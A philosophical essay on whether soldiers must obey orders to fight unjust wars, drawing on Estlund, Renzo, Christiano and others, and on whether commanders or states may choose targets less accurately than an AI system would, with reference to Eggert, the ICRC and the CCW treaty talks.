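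### The jailer and the soldier

*On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), by David Estlund, defends a position between these two. His first example is a jailer, Jason, who watched a trial on television. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best, but they were fooled into convicting a man Jason knows is innocent. Jason could let the prisoner escape without being suspected. Estlund thinks Jason must still hold him for the full twenty years, after protesting in whatever ways he can. For readers who doubt this, he offers a version in which the man did embezzle $1,000, but any sentence over five years is indefensible. The prisoner is wronged in both versions, but Estlund denies that Jason acts wrongly by carrying out the sentence.

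Jason's duty depends on the procedure that produced the order. Suppose there was no trial, and the citizens voted on whether they wanted the man in prison, with some voting to imprison him because he was a business rival. This would be fair in one way, since everyone, including the defendant, would have an equal vote. But Jason would have no duty to carry out the result, because nobody would have tried to find out whether the man was guilty. Estlund therefore requires that any mistake be an honest one, made by a procedure that is meant to find the right answer and tends to succeed.

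His argument about soldiers then runs roughly as follows.

1. A person can have a duty to carry out an order that wrongs its victim, if the order comes from a legitimate procedure that aims at justice and tends to achieve it.
2. A democracy can decide whether to go to war by such a procedure.
3. Even a good procedure will sometimes lead to an unjust war by honest mistake.
4. So soldiers can have a duty to fight in an unjust war, and to kill people who have a right not to be killed.

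McMahan had already rejected the first premise for orders to kill. He thinks no institution, however just, can make it permissible to execute someone the executioner knows to be innocent. Estlund answers that anyone who agrees must either say the jailer should ignore the verdict too or explain why execution is different from imprisonment.

The second premise is demanding. Estlund counts restricted public debate and serious official deception as signs that a state does not meet his standard, and he thinks many declarations of war have lacked the authority to bind anyone. Even a good procedure's mistakes are binding only within limits. Discussing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he assumes for the sake of argument that the American process met his standard and that the war was just only if Iraq was a serious threat. A soldier with good reason to think Iraq was not a threat would still have had to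 fight if the government's mistake was not too unreasonable. If the government's view was irrational or dishonest, he might have been free to refuse, or even required to.

### Where the comparison breaks

Massimo Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, thinks Jason's prisoner differs from people whom a foreign state attacks, because the court that convicted the prisoner has authority over him. A duty to obey the law includes a duty to accept the decisions of legitimate institutions, even some mistaken ones. So the reason the jailer must hold the prisoner may also be a reason for the prisoner to accept being held. The neighbour's people owe no obedience to the parliament that attacks them, so they have no duty to bear the harm, even if the soldiers have a duty to fight. Renzo says the same would be true if a state mistakenly ordered its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that poisoned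 people across the border.

An innocent man may have no duty to spend twenty years in prison. But the same courts protected him until they failed him, and he can still appeal to them. His relationship to the courts also seems to affect the jailer's duty. Suppose a man has always lived in another country, and a court tries him for something he supposedly did there. After a scrupulously fair hearing, it convicts him and orders an agent to kidnap him. If the agent knows he is innocent, the fairness of the hearing gives her little reason to take him, because the court had no authority to try him.

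Estlund could reply that such decisions are sometimes a state's to make, since a state may kill foreigners in a just war. But killing an aggressor's soldiers is permissible mainly because of the aggression, not because the defending state voted to resist it. In our example, parliament voted as though there were an aggressor when there was none, so its vote could not supply that justification.

### Orders that bind until a soldier is sure

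Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, does not conclude that soldiers may ignore their orders. He compares a soldier to a nurse whose doctor, trying to save a patient, tells the nurse to give the patient a pill that will in fact kill him. Renzo thinks the nurse has a *pro tanto* duty to give the pill, because a hospital could hardly function if nurses treated every instruction as advice. But if the nurse has very strong evidence that the pill is lethal, he ought to withhold it.

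Joseph Raz's account of authority has trouble with this case. On that account, an order gives the nurse a reason to act and also excludes the reasons that the doctor was supposed to consider, so the nurse may not act on the fact that the pill is lethal. Renzo replaces the exclusion with a presumption. For a soldier, his model works like this:

1. If a legitimate state acting in good faith orders a soldier to fight, he acquires a *pro tanto* duty to obey, even if the war is unjust.
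2. He must scrutinise the order more carefully the likelier a mistake is and the worse the injustice would be.
3. If he justifiably believes that the order is mistaken, and is sufficiently confident of this, he may weigh his duty to obey against his duty not to help kill innocent people. The duty not to kill will normally win.
4. If he does not reach that point, he may not weigh them, and he must fight.

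Two soldiers with the same orders can therefore have different duties in the end. One who used to work at the embassy and knows that the neighbour planned its exercise months ago may have to refuse to fight. Another who knows only what parliament has published may have to fight. A state cannot bind either soldier if it knowingly starts an unjust war or is itself seriously unjust.

On this model, the order changes what a soldier ought to do, but the neighbour's people keep all their rights. They may defend themselves, and a soldier who was justified in attacking them may still owe them an apology and compensation.

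McMahan calls this kind of view "moral alchemy" because he finds it mysterious how political relations among one group of people could help justify killing members of another. Renzo replies that the arrangement benefits both groups. If Denmark is a legitimate state acting in good faith, he argues, it is in the Swedes' interest that the Danes are bound by their state's decisions about when to fight Sweden, because otherwise groups with less concern for justice would do the fighting. This may well give Swedes a reason to prefer a world with legitimate states. But a Swede whose house the Danes are bombing by mistake has not agreed to bear the harm this arrangement causes, and its general benefit does not make her liable to attack.

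### How much the gravity of a wrong should count

In September 2025 three philosophers published comments on Renzo's model, and he replied to them. Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, objects that under the model, whether a soldier should obey depends on how confident he is but not on how bad the wrong would be. Suppose that obeying an order would help to bring about the collapse of civilisation, while disobeying it would do almost no harm. If the soldier rightly believes this but falls just short of the required confidence, he seems bound to obey under the model. Estlund thinks nobody should accept that result. A revisionist can then ask why killing innocent people is not also grave enough for an exception.

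Renzo answers that soldiers already have to scrutinise an order that might lead to serious injustice. He does not let mere suspicion cancel the order, because a war might also be necessary to prevent the collapse of civilisation, and a state could not fight it if every soldier with doubts stayed at home. This is a good reason to require more than suspicion, but it does not show that soldiers should need the same degree of confidence to disobey every order. A soldier who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he would be killing innocent people should need less further proof than one who suspects that he has been told to dig a ditch in the wrong place. Renzo has not said exactly where the threshold lies, and his model would be more plausible if the threshold were lower when obeying risks a far worse wrong than refusing.

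Estlund does not side with the revisionists. He imagines that a country called Crushia sends a million soldiers, most of whom have no reasonable choice, into Nukraine, where they kill or badly injure 450,000 people. With less than one victim for every two invaders, most of the invaders probably harm nobody. Suppose few people would die if Nukraine did not resist. If only preventing death and injury could justify killing, Nukraine would effectively have to surrender. Many people think it is allowed to fight for its independence, which suggests that something besides saving lives can justify killing people who are not to blame. Estlund argues that obedience to a legitimate authority might also justify such killing.

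Renzo thinks collective self-determination is not comparable to obedience. People have a vital interest in making decisions together, and an invader who prevents this harms them. He says he might be permitted, as a last resort, to kill someone who used violence to stop him and his family from deciding how to raise their children. Disobeying an order does not in itself make anyone worse off, so obedience isn't the sort of good that could be weighed against a life.

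If Renzo is right, self-determination matters enough to justify killing in its defence, but in our example only the neighbour can appeal to this justification. Its people are fighting to keep control of their own affairs, whereas the parliament that attacked them could have called off the war and gone on governing its own country as before.

### Whether an unjust order binds at all

In *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, Thomas Christiano (2025) suggests a simpler view, that a state has the authority to order its citizens into justified wars but not unjustified ones. He raises it against the argument about the Danes and the Swedes, in which Renzo compared a world where legitimate states may decide on war with one where they may not and less scrupulous groups would fight instead. Christiano doubts this prediction, since ordinary police might suppress many such groups. He also asks why we should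 not compare the first world with one where states can oblige people to fight only in justified wars. He admits that under this alternative, a state might be unable to fight when it should if too many people wrongly thought the war was unjust.

Renzo replies that an authority whose orders bind only when they are correct is useless. If citizens had to work out the right way to dispose of industrial waste before they knew whether a regulation bound them, they would gain nothing from having a regulator. But this shows only that people should not investigate every order. An order can lack authority without anyone realising it, just as a banknote can be forged even though shopkeepers accept it. Soldiers could normally treat orders as binding, and those who unknowingly fought in an unjust war would have an excuse but not a justification.

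The philosopher Luciano Venezia objects to Renzo's model. He argues that if an authority such as the state is permitted to issue an order, the order is within its jurisdiction and creates an obligation. Otherwise, the order is outside its jurisdiction and does not create even a small duty to obey.

Renzo defends such duties by comparing orders to promises. Suppose you promise to turn on a friend's irrigation system while he is away, then discover that doing so would electrocute his neighbour. Renzo thinks you had a real duty to keep the promise, but your duty not to harm the neighbour outweighs it. If you had known about the danger when you made the promise, it would not have bound you. He says Venezia, who also draws on promises, overlooks this difference.

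Mrs Clarke is safe on either account, as long as you discover the fault. The dispute matters more for a soldier who has doubts but not enough confidence to defeat the presumption. Renzo says that he must fight and is justified in doing so. Venezia and Sánchez Brígido (2023), in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, deny that he is justified, because killing innocent people goes against what he has reason to do. Renzo replies that this assumes a duty to obey cannot provide a justification, which is the point in dispute. He compares the soldier to a judge who knows a man is guilty but must acquit him because the court threw out the crucial evidence. But the rules that bind the judge protect the man she is judging, whereas the soldier's duty to obey works against the person he kills.

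### Fellow citizens and foreigners

Christiano also describes a case in which disobedience would seem to wrong the soldier's fellow citizens. Suppose the majority in parliament thinks that a probable attack justifies striking first, while the minority thinks that only a nearly certain one does. Both sides have good reasons and are confident of their views. Renzo's model seems to imply that everyone in the minority should refuse to fight. But if they refuse, Christiano thinks, they may fail to treat the majority as equals, since a fair vote is how equals settle their disagreements. On the other hand, the people they would attack took no part in the vote, and nobody is treating *them* as equals. He concludes that these citizens face a genuine dilemma between conflicting duties.

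In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, Christopher Kutz (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by imagining Jose, a volunteer soldier who fights lawfully in a war he later accepts was unjust. Jose meets Hana, a villager whom his actions have widowed. He could tell her that he was justified at the time and that she should direct her objections to his president. Kutz thinks this would be a bad answer because it treats Jose as only a soldier with a role to perform. In Kutz's view, Jose had a duty to obey and a duty to resist, and neither outweighed the other. Jose should therefore regret what he did, and Hana has something to forgive.

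Renzo proposes to test for such dilemmas by asking whether each side would have a legitimate complaint if the person chose against it. In an example he takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. Whichever he chooses, the other side could reasonably complain. But if Jose had been confident that the war was unjust and had refused to fight, his fellow citizens could hardly complain that he should have helped to kill innocent people. Regret does not show that Jose faced a dilemma either. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will regret it terribly and may want to apologise, although he had no conflict of duties.

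Renzo's test seems right about the confident soldier, and it makes Christiano's dilemma less severe. The outvoted minority can show respect for their fellow citizens by arguing openly and accepting a penalty for refusing to fight. They cannot make comparable amends to someone they have killed. The test is less helpful when Jose is unsure whether the war is just, since Hana can complain that he killed her husband despite his doubt.

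Kutz has a more practical worry about Renzo's model. A government has an answer to every criticism of its war, so a soldier who reads both sides will rarely become confident enough to refuse to fight. Under Renzo's model, almost every soldier in a generally just state should then obey, which is also Walzer's view.

### When an AI system judges wars better

None of these philosophers considers an AI system that judges wars better than governments do, so the consequences for their arguments have to be inferred. Suppose such a system had told parliament, the public and the soldiers that the neighbour's troops were only on exercise, and suppose its record on such questions was far better than the intelligence services'.

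Soldiers would reach Renzo's threshold much more easily, because they would have more evidence than the competing claims of the government and its critics. A soldier who had read the assessment and knew the system's record could justifiably be confident that the war was a mistake. Soldiers would then normally have a duty to refuse to fight in a war that their state started against the system's advice.

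It would also be harder for the parliament to make an *honest* mistake. In his 2025 paper, Estlund limits his argument to states that have done all that can be expected to avoid fighting unjustly and have weighed whatever evidence the soldier has. A parliament that never consulted the system would not meet those conditions. One that consulted it and rejected its finding would need a reason to think the finding was wrong. Wanting to decide for itself is not such a reason, because it provides no evidence about what troops are doing across a border, though it might be a good reason to keep a town's budget in human hands.

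Renzo's model depends partly on the premise that legitimate states are generally better placed than individuals to judge what people ought to do. If an AI system is better placed still, human governments have a weaker claim to decide. Suppose the Danish government would wrongly attack Sweden in one crisis out of 50, while the system would wrongly recommend an attack in one out of 500. If the Swedes' interests are part of why Danish soldiers should obey their government, those interests give the soldiers a stronger reason to follow the system.

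This does not turn the system into an authority, because people also need the state to coordinate them. Renzo discusses Victor Tadros's argument that machines could do this without any authority. If everyone had agreed to follow whatever solution a machine picked at random, they would all act together although nobody had given an order. Renzo answers that such an agreement would already have solved the problem, since people need an authority when they have not agreed on how to coordinate. An accurate assessment of a war would not by itself hold an army together either. If half the soldiers followed the system and the rest followed their officers, the result might be worse than if they had all followed one or the other. The Danes could avoid this by passing a law that forbade their government to start a war when the system found no threat. The law would use the system's better judgment, but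 it would have authority because the Danes had adopted it.

Arguments from self-government depend less on how accurate the machine is. Christiano's reason for accepting a fair vote holds even if someone else would have judged better. Estlund prefers democracy to rule by experts partly because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Some Catholics might choose the Pope and his advisers as the experts, while John Stuart Mill would have favoured the educated. People might generally accept an AI system as a judge of troop movements, since they can check its judgments afterwards. They would be less likely to accept its judgment on whether a probable attack justifies war, the question that divided Christiano's majority and minority, because no later event will show who was right.

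But a claim based on self-government is a claim against fellow citizens, or against those who would take the decision away from them. It gives a community no claim over outsiders, as Wellman also holds, because outsiders are not part of the "self" that governs. So the parliament may have a right not to be replaced by a machine as the body that decides on war, but its neighbours have no duty to put up with its mistakes.

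A community has a better claim to err when it mistakenly decides not to fight. Renzo notes that a self-governing people may decide not to resist an invader, and that anyone who used lethal force on its behalf would violate its right to decide. Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that the country could drive the invader out within a month with few casualties, but the people vote to surrender. They will all lose their independence, including those who voted to fight. This may be a terrible mistake, but unless they had promised to defend someone else, it mainly harms the people who made it.

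## Choosing targets when a machine would make fewer mistakes

A country can be right to fight and still kill the wrong people. Suppose the commander who picks his own targets is resisting an unprovoked invasion by striking the invader's supply lines across the border. In 1,000 attacks he will wrongly kill 60 people, such as a family whose van he mistakes for an ammunition truck. An AI system would wrongly kill 40 and do just as much damage to the enemy's army. He knows both figures and still chooses the targets himself.

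The difference of 20 deaths is a net figure, because the machine makes mistakes of its own. It might spare 30 people the commander would have killed and kill 10 he would have spared. Nobody can tell in advance who these people are. If 100,000 villagers live within range and share the risk evenly, each has a 6 in 10,000 chance of dying by the commander's mistake and a 4 in 10,000 chance of dying by the machine's. If the commander's choice is an exercise of a right to err, somebody must hold that right, and exercising it results in 20 more deaths.

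### Who could hold the right

The commander is the least promising candidate for a right to err. Like a judge, he makes decisions about other people as his job, and his interest in doing it his own way cannot count for much against their lives. Parry and Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, describe a case that suggests he even has a duty to defer. A soldier, Private, is fighting in an unjust war that he believes is just. His general knows better which enemy soldiers the army has to kill to win, so Private will kill fewer people if he obeys than if he picks his own targets. Everyone he kills has a right not to be killed, but Parry and Viehoff think he should still let the general guide him, because he will then do less wrong. The commander has the same reason to follow a machine that makes fewer mistakes.

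But following a better judge does not cancel the victims' rights. Parry and Viehoff imagine a lifeguard who doesn't know where a hidden sandbank lies because she skipped part of her training. An old man on the beach directs her along it, and she saves two swimmers while a third drowns. She was right to follow his directions, but she still wronged the third swimmer, whom she could have saved if she had attended the training. Similarly, Private may owe compensation to the people he kills, even though he would have killed more without the general. If the machine wrongly kills 40 villagers, the army is not excused from compensating their families just because it used the best system available.

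Parry and Viehoff also argue that a person need not follow a better judge if he could do something better still. If the commander would wrongly kill just 25 people by attacking only when he and the machine agreed, he should do that, and he would have no duty to hand the decision over completely.

The commander might object that if he must kill, he should at least kill on his own judgment, since he has to live with it. That wish is understandable, and it may give him a reason to resign his command, as a doctor may refuse to carry out a plan she thinks harmful. But it can't justify killing 20 more people so that the decision feels more like his own.

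His fellow citizens have a better claim. The army acts in their name, and they may insist that people they have authorised should command it. If an ally secretly installed the AI system at headquarters, they could fairly complain that nobody had asked them. But a vote at home gives them no authority over the villagers across the border, so they cannot ask the villagers to accept the extra deaths. It would be different if the machine's only advantage were losing fewer of the country's own volunteers, and those volunteers had said they preferred a human commander, because they would be accepting a risk to themselves.

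The villagers could accept the extra risk of having a human commander choose targets, just as a defendant may ask for a human judge who makes more mistakes. But nobody has asked the villagers. If they did accept the risk, the right to err would be theirs, and the commander would be choosing targets because they wanted him to.

### When the victims are the community's own members

When the victims are insiders, sceptics about a right to err in war cannot object that a community has no authority over outsiders. Suppose the invader has occupied the country's eastern province, where 200,000 people live within range of the commander's guns. They are citizens and can vote. Parliament debates the figures of 60 and 40 and decides to keep human commanders, because its members want humans to remain in charge of the country's defence.

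The extra risk to each person in range is 1 in 10,000, a little less than an average American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. Democracies often make decisions like this. A parliament that raises a speed limit or closes a small hospital knows that some citizens will die as a result, and few people think a foreign government would be entitled to reverse the decision. If self-government includes the authority to trade some safety for other things, it is not obvious why those things should exclude human command of the army.

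One difference is that the danger falls almost entirely on the east. If the country has five million people, 96 percent of them give up no safety by voting for human commanders. This would be less troubling if the province held its own referendum and supported human commanders. But even if 70 percent voted in favour, the shells would also fall on the people who voted against and on children who could not vote.

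Another difference is that when a hospital closes, the state fails to save people, whereas here its own army shells and kills them by mistake. An army that fires into its own towns owes the people there every precaution that would not weaken the defence, and the machine is assumed to be one. The 20 people who die because parliament declined to use it would have a strong complaint that the army violated their rights.

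Parliament also seems to gain little in return. Self-government depends a great deal on a people deciding for themselves whether to fight, what to fight for, what losses to accept and when to make peace. Whether a particular van is carrying shells or a family is a question of fact, and nobody expresses the country's character by answering it. Getting that answer right matters more than giving it oneself, so the question meets Raz's independence condition. If parliament sets the aims and limits, lets the machine identify targets within them, and can switch it off, the country is still defending itself.

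So parliament probably ought to use the machine. If it refuses, it may still have a claim against an ally seizing control of its guns. Wellman's point about outsiders does not count against this claim, because here the state wrongs only its own citizens. The ally could argue with parliament or decline to supply more shells. Taking over another country's army to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk seems excessive to me, though I would think differently if the machine could save 2,000 people instead of 20. Øverland and Barry would deny that parliament has even this claim. Even if parliament does have it, the residents of the east can still hold parliament responsible for what it did to them.

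### Stopping an attack and ordering one

The commander might want to stop an attack that the machine proposes, or order one that it advises against. The power to stop attacks, however badly he uses it, will not lead him to kill anyone the machine would have spared, but the power to order attacks against its advice will.

Armies already give people vetoes of this kind. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that a human operator supervises almost all current autonomous weapons in real time. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles, for example, let the operator cancel or suspend an attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) has urged states to keep in their draft rules both an ability to deactivate such weapons and an assurance that only a human can change their targets. Deactivation is purely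 a veto, but a person who can change the targets can add some as well as remove them.

Two incidents from the 1980s show why people find vetoes attractive. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had correctly recorded it climbing.

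But holding back can also get people killed. A year before the *Vincennes* incident, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at another American ship, the *Stark*, in the same waters, killing thirty-seven sailors. The *Stark* did not fire back, and its automatic defensive gun was on standby.

Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 attacks and the commander stops 100 of them. Ten of these would each have wrongly killed one person, and the other 90 were aimed at real rocket launchers. His vetoes save ten people, but if more than ten of the 90 launchers he spared go on to kill somebody, the vetoes will lead to more deaths than they prevent. A launcher that is shelling a town could easily kill someone.

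The two kinds of mistake still differ morally. If the commander wrongly stops an attack, he fails to protect the people in the town, whom the invader then kills, but if he wrongly orders one, he kills the family in the van himself. Most people think it is worse to kill than to fail to prevent a killing. An attack he has stopped can also often go ahead an hour later, whereas he cannot take back a shell. These are good reasons to require a human's agreement before an attack, but they rest on caution and respect for the people in the van, not on any value in the commander having the last word. He also has a duty to defend the town, so its residents can complain if he leaves them to the rockets because he prefers his own opinion to a better one.

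A veto over a machine's decision to fire becomes a right to err when the person who uses it bears the harm of a mistake. Suppose a soldier is alone at a checkpoint when a car approaches, and a reliable system estimates a 90 percent chance that it carries a bomb. He looks at the driver, thinks the system is wrong and holds his fire. If only his own life is at risk, he seems entitled to do this, even if he is making a terrible mistake. The case would be very different if ten colleagues were asleep behind him, because his mistake could kill them too. A community could make a similar choice by ordering its army never to fire without a human's agreement, if the people who would bear the added losses accept them.

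A right to order an attack against the machine's advice is much harder to defend. When the system reports that the van contains a family and the commander fires anyway, he kills people on evidence he knows is worse. He may have information the system lacks, such as a scout's radio report, but then he should enter it and see whether the advice changes. If there is no time for that, and commanders with fresh reports judge such cases better, then the machine is not the better decider, and he would be right to rely on the report, but only because it makes him more accurate.

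### Linda Eggert on autonomised harming

In 2023 the philosopher Linda Eggert asked what should count, besides the number of people harmed, when we consider letting a machine decide whom to harm. She was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a single kind of task, such as driving a car or identifying hostile targets. She argues against what she calls *autonomised* harming, in which an algorithm, and no human, decides whether to harm and whom.

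1. Decisions about whether and whom to harm call for *moral receptiveness*, which is the ability to notice what is morally at stake, to reason about it in unfamiliar situations, and to care about getting it right.
2. Narrow AI systems do not have this ability.
3. We owe it to one another, as far as we can, to entrust moral judgments only to agents who are capable of wanting to do the right thing.
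4. So we have a reason not to let such systems decide whom to harm, even if they would harm fewer people.

Eggert supports the third premise by pointing out that we would not appoint psychopaths as judges in criminal courts. But that may be because we expect psychopaths to judge badly. To test her premise, we would have to imagine a psychopath whose verdicts are more accurate than anyone else's, and some defendants might reasonably prefer him. Frightened and exhausted soldiers are also often not receptive to much. Eggert replies that this only shows that we should not trust every human with such decisions either.

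The argument matters more for some of an army's decisions than for others. If people have already settled what counts as a target and how much danger to civilians is acceptable, a system needs little moral judgment to tell ammunition trucks from family vans. Deciding how many civilian deaths would be too many to justify destroying a bridge, however, is entirely a moral judgment. The 20 extra deaths in our example could all come from misidentified vehicles, in which case the machine could prevent them without taking over any decision that calls for moral receptiveness.

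Eggert also denies that a villager killed by an autonomous weapon has merely suffered bad luck. Her death may look that way because we normally think that someone violates a right by breaching a duty, and a machine has no duties. But Eggert doubts that we can always trace the harm to a person who did wrong. In the commander's case we usually can. He knows when he switches the system on that it will wrongly kill about 40 people in 1,000 attacks, so he owes it to the people in range to have a very good reason for using it.

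Eggert takes seriously the worry that nobody would answer for what autonomous weapons do, because it is valuable for wrongdoers to put right what they have done. But she notes that victims can be entitled to compensation even when nobody is to blame. She also thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer a world with more victims just because somebody would be responsible for them. On her view, accountability alone is unlikely to justify the 20 deaths. She leaves open how much accountability weighs against smaller differences, and she does not say how many lives moral receptiveness is worth.

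Humans can sometimes be excused for mistakes that machines cannot. A soldier who shoots a civilian in terror may not deserve blame, and Eggert concludes that the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter than the rules for people. That is plausible as a standard for designers, but it does not help a commander choose between a soldier and a machine, because excusing the soldier does not reduce the harm to the civilian.

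None of Eggert's reasons gives the commander a right to err. The duty in her third premise would require him to keep the decision even if he wanted to give it up.

### What the people targeted are owed

The best argument for leaving the decision to a human starts from the person being targeted. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He later explained that he had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers seemed too much like himself.

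The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot the man. If a machine had shot him, it would have made no mistake, and his death would not be among its 40 wrongful killings. A count of wrongful deaths therefore leaves out Orwell's decision to spare him. Killing a person deliberately takes everything he has, and one can argue that he is entitled to have that decision made by someone who understands the loss and could be moved to stop. A machine may classify him correctly, but it does not understand the loss, and if it spared him, it would be following a rule.

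Red Cross and UN officials have made similar arguments. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes a Red Cross expert saying that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that the heads of both organisations called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line".

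One objection is that killing in war is seldom like Orwell's decision. A gunner who shells a wood ten miles away never sees who is in it. Shelling still differs somewhat from using an autonomous weapon, because somebody chose to fire at that wood at that moment and could have chosen not to, while a person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will strike, or exactly when. But if the argument requires the killer to see the victim as a person, it condemns most artillery and bombing too. It is also little comfort to the family in the van, because the commander did look at them and mistook their van for an ammunition truck.

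Another difficulty is that the people at risk may prefer the machine. A villager can normally waive a duty that others owe her, and she may care more about reducing her risk of death from 6 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 than about who decides. It would be strange to insist that she accept the greater risk because her dignity requires a human decision.

Some people think that nobody can waive certain claims to dignity. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on dwarf-throwing, in which customers threw a man with dwarfism onto a mattress for entertainment, although the man wanted to keep the job. The court held that respect for human dignity was part of public order, regardless of his consent. A defender of the ruling could say that the spectacle also degraded other people with dwarfism. Even so, an unwaivable right to a human decision would lead to the deaths of some of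 the villagers, which is a far greater harm than the man's loss of work.

The villagers cannot all get what they want, however, because one army fires at the whole area. Those who prefer the machine cannot waive the claim for neighbours who don't. The villagers may also face different risks. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 are herders who carry rifles to protect against wolves, and the machine tends to mistake them for soldiers. The commander would wrongly kill two herders and the machine would kill ten, so their risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 while the area as a whole became safer. The herders could object that it is unfair to make others safer by putting them in more danger. Their objection would be just as strong if a human officer tended to make the same mistake.

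Enemy soldiers have the least reason to waive the claim to a human decision, because a more accurate weapon is more dangerous to them and a human might hesitate. If they are owed that decision, their claim conflicts with the civilians' interest in the machine. An army could partly satisfy both by attacking people only when a human and the machine agree. The soldier would get his human decision, and the villagers would be spared any attack that either the commander or the machine recognized as a mistake. But the army would make fewer attacks, which may leave rocket launchers in place.

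Most of this argument concerns how others must treat a person they might kill, not anyone's self-determination. The exception is the power to waive, since a villager who chose the less accurate human would be exercising a right to err, as the defendant does. In practice, armies do not ask enemy civilians what they prefer. A commander who has to guess should assume that most of them want the smaller chance of dying, unless he has good evidence otherwise.

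### Evidence on accuracy

The figures of 60 and 40 are invented. To replace them with real ones, researchers would need to have people and machines judge the same possible targets under the conditions of a real war, then find out who or what was there. No public study seems to have done this, and the public evidence is not enough to establish whether people or machines choose targets more accurately in war.

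Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one American corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while the US military's Maven system managed about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. AI has improved greatly since then, and recognising a tank is only part of choosing a target. Also in 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, reported that Israeli officers had relied on a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to its sources, a sample check had found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Even if the 90 percent figure is correct, we would need to know how often officers were right about the same people without the system to tell which made fewer mistakes.

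Finding out who was at the site of a strike is difficult. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The drone crew had followed a white car for hours, believing its driver was planning an attack. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated. Most strikes never receive such scrutiny, so an army's count of its own mistakes is probably too low, whether people or machines chose the targets.

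The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) responds to promises of more precise weapons by saying that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have not gone better for civilians, but it gives no figures. Its *Frequently asked questions* also says that military AI often increases the risks to civilians. These statements are a reason to distrust the weapons' promoters, but they do not show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, because armies in those conflicts may have used precise weapons to attack more often or with less restraint.

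A single accuracy figure might mislead, because a machine might decide better than a person about one kind of target and worse about another. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, with things that are military only while someone uses them for military purposes. An army may borrow a civilian bus to move troops in the morning and return it by the afternoon. A weapon that recognises radars almost perfectly could still misjudge whether the bus is a military target at a given moment.

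### The treaty talks and the reasons for human control

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes the hopes that followed. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and a Peruvian ambassador had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028.

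The treaty's review conference in Geneva that November did not go that far. According to JURIST, the convention requires consensus, and the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will instead work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The Red Cross regretted the result. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should take fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

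States have given mainly legal reasons for human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, calls for human judgment and control so that attacks comply with the laws of war. Those laws require armies to tell civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Under the draft, people must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects and deactivate it in time, and they cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. The draft also calls for safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which suggests that its purpose is not to protect an officer's authority for his own sake.

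The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives similar reasons for wanting a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. In its position paper on the law, the ICRC adds that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. It expressly leaves ethical concerns out of that paper and raises them elsewhere.

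If a machine made fewer mistakes, the argument from danger to civilians would become an argument for using it. The legal argument would still hold until states changed the law, because the law requires a human judgment whether or not the human judges better. This requirement is a duty, though it slightly resembles a right to err, and it doesn't permit a commander to ignore good advice.

Nobody in these sources argues that commanders or states have a right to make worse targeting choices than a machine would. The expert group's draft repeats an old rule that the right of warring parties to choose their methods "is not unlimited". The closest claim to self-determination comes from governments that resist new rules. Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. Turkey, according to another United Nations transcript,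 stated for the record that references to human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control, and that nothing in the report should limit legitimate weapons research. These governments want to decide for themselves which weapons to build and how to use them, but they are defending their freedom to let machines choose targets.
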